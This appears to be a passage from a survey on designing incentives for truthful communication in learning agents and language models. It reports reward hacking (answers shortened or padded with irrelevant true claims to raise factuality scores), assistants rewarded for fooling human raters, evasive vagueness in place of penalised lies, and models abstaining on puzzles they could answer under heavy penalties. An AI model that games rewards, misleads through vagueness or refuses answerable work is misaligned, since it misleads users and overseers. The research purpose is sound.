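Measures of good communication often leave out part of what matters. Rewarding agents for reconstructing an input made their codes more meaningful only to the extent that the designer's measure of distance captured meaning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when they trained language models to give accurate long answers. Rewarding only the proportion of true claims led to shorter and less detailed answers. Such a reward can favour short answers because an answer with a single true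 claim scores 100 per cent, while one with 45 true claims and 5 false ones scores 90.

Rewarding detail as well as accuracy left another loophole. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers added a third term, which rewards an answer if another model prefers it to the original model's answer. With all three terms, the rate of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23 per cent more supported claims. But such fixes can be incomplete. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward with separate terms for factuality and relevance, and found that adding true but irrelevant claims still increased the reward, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term.

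A designer could avoid choosing a measure by basing the sender's reward for a message on the receiver's own estimate of its future reward. *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (Unger and Bruni, 2020) does this in a small grid world, where the sender sees everything and the receiver sees only its own cell and the one in front. Frequent messages greatly shortened the receiver's search for its target. The receiver's estimate is a reasonable guide as long as experience keeps correcting it, but a message that made the receiver falsely optimistic would also raise the estimate.

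### Assistance games

The most thorough way to change an agent's goal is to give it the same goal as the person it assists. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what the reward depends on. If the worked example were an assistance game, the sender's gain of 3 would disappear, and a lie that lowered the person's reward by 5 would lower the assistant's by 5 too.

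*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with the usual practice of training assistants on human ratings. People sometimes give high ratings to unhelpful answers that fool them, which rewards deception. In an assistance game, fooling the person earns no reward, because the reward depends on whether the person's goal is met.

The researchers tested the idea in the building game Minecraft. A simulated person tries to build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see and has to infer from the person's actions. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. Working alone, the simulated person completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. With the new assistant, which predicts the person's actions and plans ahead, the pair completed 80 per cent and the person needed 158 building actions.

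This shows that an assistant can learn to help with a goal it has to infer, but the experiment did not test deception. The trainers could also calculate the true reward because they had chosen the house. For most real tasks, a trainer can only estimate what a person wants. If the estimate comes from the person's approval, the assistant again has an incentive to mislead that person.

Agents that share a goal can also learn not to act. When Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant built almost nothing. Early in training its blocks were usually wrong, so before it had learned to predict the plan, it had learned to avoid placing blocks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. The methods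 are guaranteed to earn, in the long run, at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of strategies would have earned.

Even a perfectly aligned assistant may sometimes withhold information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found three reasons for this:

- The assistant may know something that it has no direct way to say. For example, if it hides the specifications of exactly those products it knows to be faulty, the person can learn which ones to avoid. The researchers proved that some optimal solution always exists in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing, but the two sides may need an unnatural convention to reach it.
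- If the person simply picks whatever looks best at the moment, hiding some facts can reveal what the person values. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant directly.
- A person who makes more mistakes when given full information may choose better with less of it.

Emmons and colleagues don't call this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. A person who doesn't know the policy could form false beliefs. So a shared goal removes the motive to harm the receiver, but doesn't ensure that the receiver is told everything.

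### Silence and vagueness under penalties

The best argument for changing goals is that a fined sender still gains from the receiver's false belief, so it will favour any way of producing that belief that the fine doesn't cover. Suppose the sender could also give a vague answer, which raises its own payoff by 2 and reduces the receiver's payoff by 4. The table compares a fine of 20 for false statements, when one in five is detected, with a share of 0.7.

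| Message | Receiver's loss | Sender's gain, no remedy | Sender's gain, with fine | Sender's gain, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague answer | 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Lie | 5 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |

Fining the sender for lying stops the lie, but the sender switches to the vague answer, and the receiver loses almost as much as it did from the lie. Sharing rewards between the agents makes the truth the sender's best choice without requiring the designer to define vagueness.

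People make similar substitutions. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (2011), a leader who had to state a precise value to a follower often lied. When vague messages were allowed, the leader used them for values in the middle of the range, and the follower didn't seem to notice the concealment. *Deceptive Communication* found that people with a conflict of interest prefer evasion to direct lies, especially when they can tell part of the truth. It attributes this to the psychological discomfort of lying, which learning agents may not feel, but a fine on false statements would give them a comparable reason to evade. When *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) banned vagueness by requiring precise disclosures, the messages became easier to interpret, but fewer kinds of sender disclosed anything.

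Penalties can also silence honest senders, because an inspector who finds a false statement may not know whether it was a lie or a mistake. With the fine in the table, a sender that makes an honest mistake in one report out of ten loses 0.4 per report on average. If the sender gains less than that from reporting, it does better by staying silent.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) measured this effect in a small language model trained on logic puzzles. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −λ. If the model is right with probability c, its expected reward for answering is c − λ(1 − c), so it should answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ).

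| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | About 15% of answers wrong, almost no abstention |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | Under 2% wrong; abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% wrong; still answered most easy puzzles |
| 20 | 95% | Abstained on every puzzle |

Under a penalty of 20, complete silence earned less than a model could have earned by answering. Silence earns nothing, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20. That model had at one point abstained on 97 per cent of easy puzzles before it began answering them again. A heavy penalty can therefore keep a learner silent even when it could answer well enough to earn a reward.

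The score for refusing to answer matters as much as the penalty for a false answer. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that models almost stopped refusing when a refusal scored the same as a false answer, but kept some refusals when it scored between a false answer and a correct one. Merely telling models about a penalty has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that wrong answers would lose up to 100 points, and the models still typically refused to answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

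### Constraints between different owners

Constraints are more useful when a designer can't set the sender's goal. A market operator, for example, doesn't train the agents that trade there, and their owners may refuse to change them. But the operator can require deposits, fine agents for false reports or exclude offenders. This works as long as the agents, or the owners who retrain them, respond to the losses.

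Some limits are also easier to verify than goals. An operator can count an agent's messages, but would find it much harder to establish that another company's network gives a weight of 0.6 to its customers' rewards. Even the reward-sharing contract proposed by Willis and colleagues needs a currency that all the agents value and a court or automatic payment system to enforce it. Changing the goals of agents with different owners therefore still depends on a constraint, and a sender that can already lie safely has little reason to sign such a contract.

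Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also argue in *Position* that constraints make developers easier to hold accountable. If a developer promises that at most 1 per cent of an agent's reports will be false, others can check the promise and see if the limit is relaxed. A fixed penalty in the training reward sets no such limit, so a developer can lower the penalty to improve performance and the change will look like routine tuning.

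A fixed penalty can also take many attempts to set. In one example, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that removed at least half of a neural network's connections without removing too many. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried seven values for the weight of each behavioural requirement and found that a smaller proportion of combinations succeeded as the number of requirements rose from one to three.

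### Whether a penalty is just another goal

One could object that adding a constraint is not really different from changing an agent's goal. A learning agent maximizes a number, and subtracting a fine from that number changes the agent's goal just as adding a share of another agent's reward does. In the worked example, a fine of 15 with one lie in five detected reduces the gain from lying to exactly zero, and so does a share of 0.6.

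Both remedies are terms in the sender's reward, but sharing depends on the receiver's welfare and the fine depends on what an inspector can observe. Their effects therefore differ when circumstances change. If the detection rate falls by half, the fined sender gains 1.5 by lying, while the sharing sender is unaffected. If the receiver's loss doubles to 10, the sharing sender loses 3 by lying, while the fined sender is still indifferent.

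A strict limit can also restrict a sender to occasional use of a signal, which a fixed penalty can't do. Suppose a designer wants a sender to use an alarm in at most one round in twenty, and each use gives the sender a reward of 3. The sender will use the alarm every round if the penalty per use is below 3, and never if it is above 3. At exactly 3 the sender has no preference, so the penalty doesn't hold it to one round in twenty.

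Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with an agent that patrols two sites. From its base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between its two options at random achieves this. But suppose the designer pays 1 for each step at the base and w for each step at either site:

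- If w is above 1, the agent stays at one site forever.
- If w is below 1, it returns to base after every visit and spends only half its time at the sites, when it needs to spend two-thirds.
- If w is 1, every route earns the same, so the reward doesn't steer the agent at all.

Rewarding the agent more for one site than for the other makes it neglect the site with the lower reward. The researchers therefore keep adjusting the rewards, raising a site's reward when the agent has visited it too little and lowering it when the agent has visited enough. They proved that the agent, which can see the current rewards, then meets the requirements in the long run and spends nearly as much time as possible at the base. However, the adjustments have to continue after training, because no fixed set of rewards is guaranteed to work.

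Defenders of the objection can reply that the agent is still maximizing a reward, only with more information about its situation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) supports this reply by proving that penalties can reproduce several kinds of constraint in a suitably extended problem. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) finds that some constrained problems do not fit its formal account of the goals a single reward can express. The objection is therefore correct about fixed penalties. For limits on long-run behaviour, it holds only if the designer may also change what the agent keeps track of, which is a larger change than adding a penalty.

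### Truthful reports from the structure of a network

Designers can sometimes improve communication without changing rewards or charging fines, as changing the closing rule did in the bargaining game. *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026) shows that the choice of who talks to whom can make honest reports worthwhile.

In Pin's model, each agent gets a noisy measurement of the same unknown quantity and sends private reports to its neighbours in a network. It then chooses a number and loses more the further that number is from the true quantity and from its neighbours' choices. If every member of a group is linked to every other, truthful reporting is an equilibrium. When they all report truthfully, the members have the same measurements and choose the same number, so a false report would only push a neighbour away from the number the sender wants to choose.

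This no longer holds when three agents form a line and only the middle one hears from both others. In Pin's example, the middle agent multiplies the first agent's report by 0.2, because it has three measurements to combine. The first agent has only two and multiplies its own measurement by 0.3. It does better when the middle agent's choice is closer to its own, so its best report is 5/4 of what it measured, such as 5 for a measurement of 4. This lowers its expected loss from about 0.41 to 0.39, a small gain that is enough to rule out full honesty as an equilibrium.

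The agents in this model disagree only because they have different information. In the worked example, the sender gains 3 by lying even if both sides know the same facts about everything else, so linking all the agents would not stop the lie. Because babbling also remains an equilibrium in every network, a well-designed network makes honest reporting possible but does not guarantee it.

Agents that choose their own links may also form groups that are honest but wasteful, because those with the most precise measurements prefer to link with each other. Suppose two agents have measurements with a precision of 3, two have measurements with a precision of 1, and the knowledge all four share beforehand has a precision of 1. If the penalty for each link is large enough to limit groups to pairs, the two more precise agents pair up and leave the other two together. The four agents' expected losses,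 excluding link penalties, then total 0.95. Mixed pairs would reduce the total to 0.80, with equally truthful reports.
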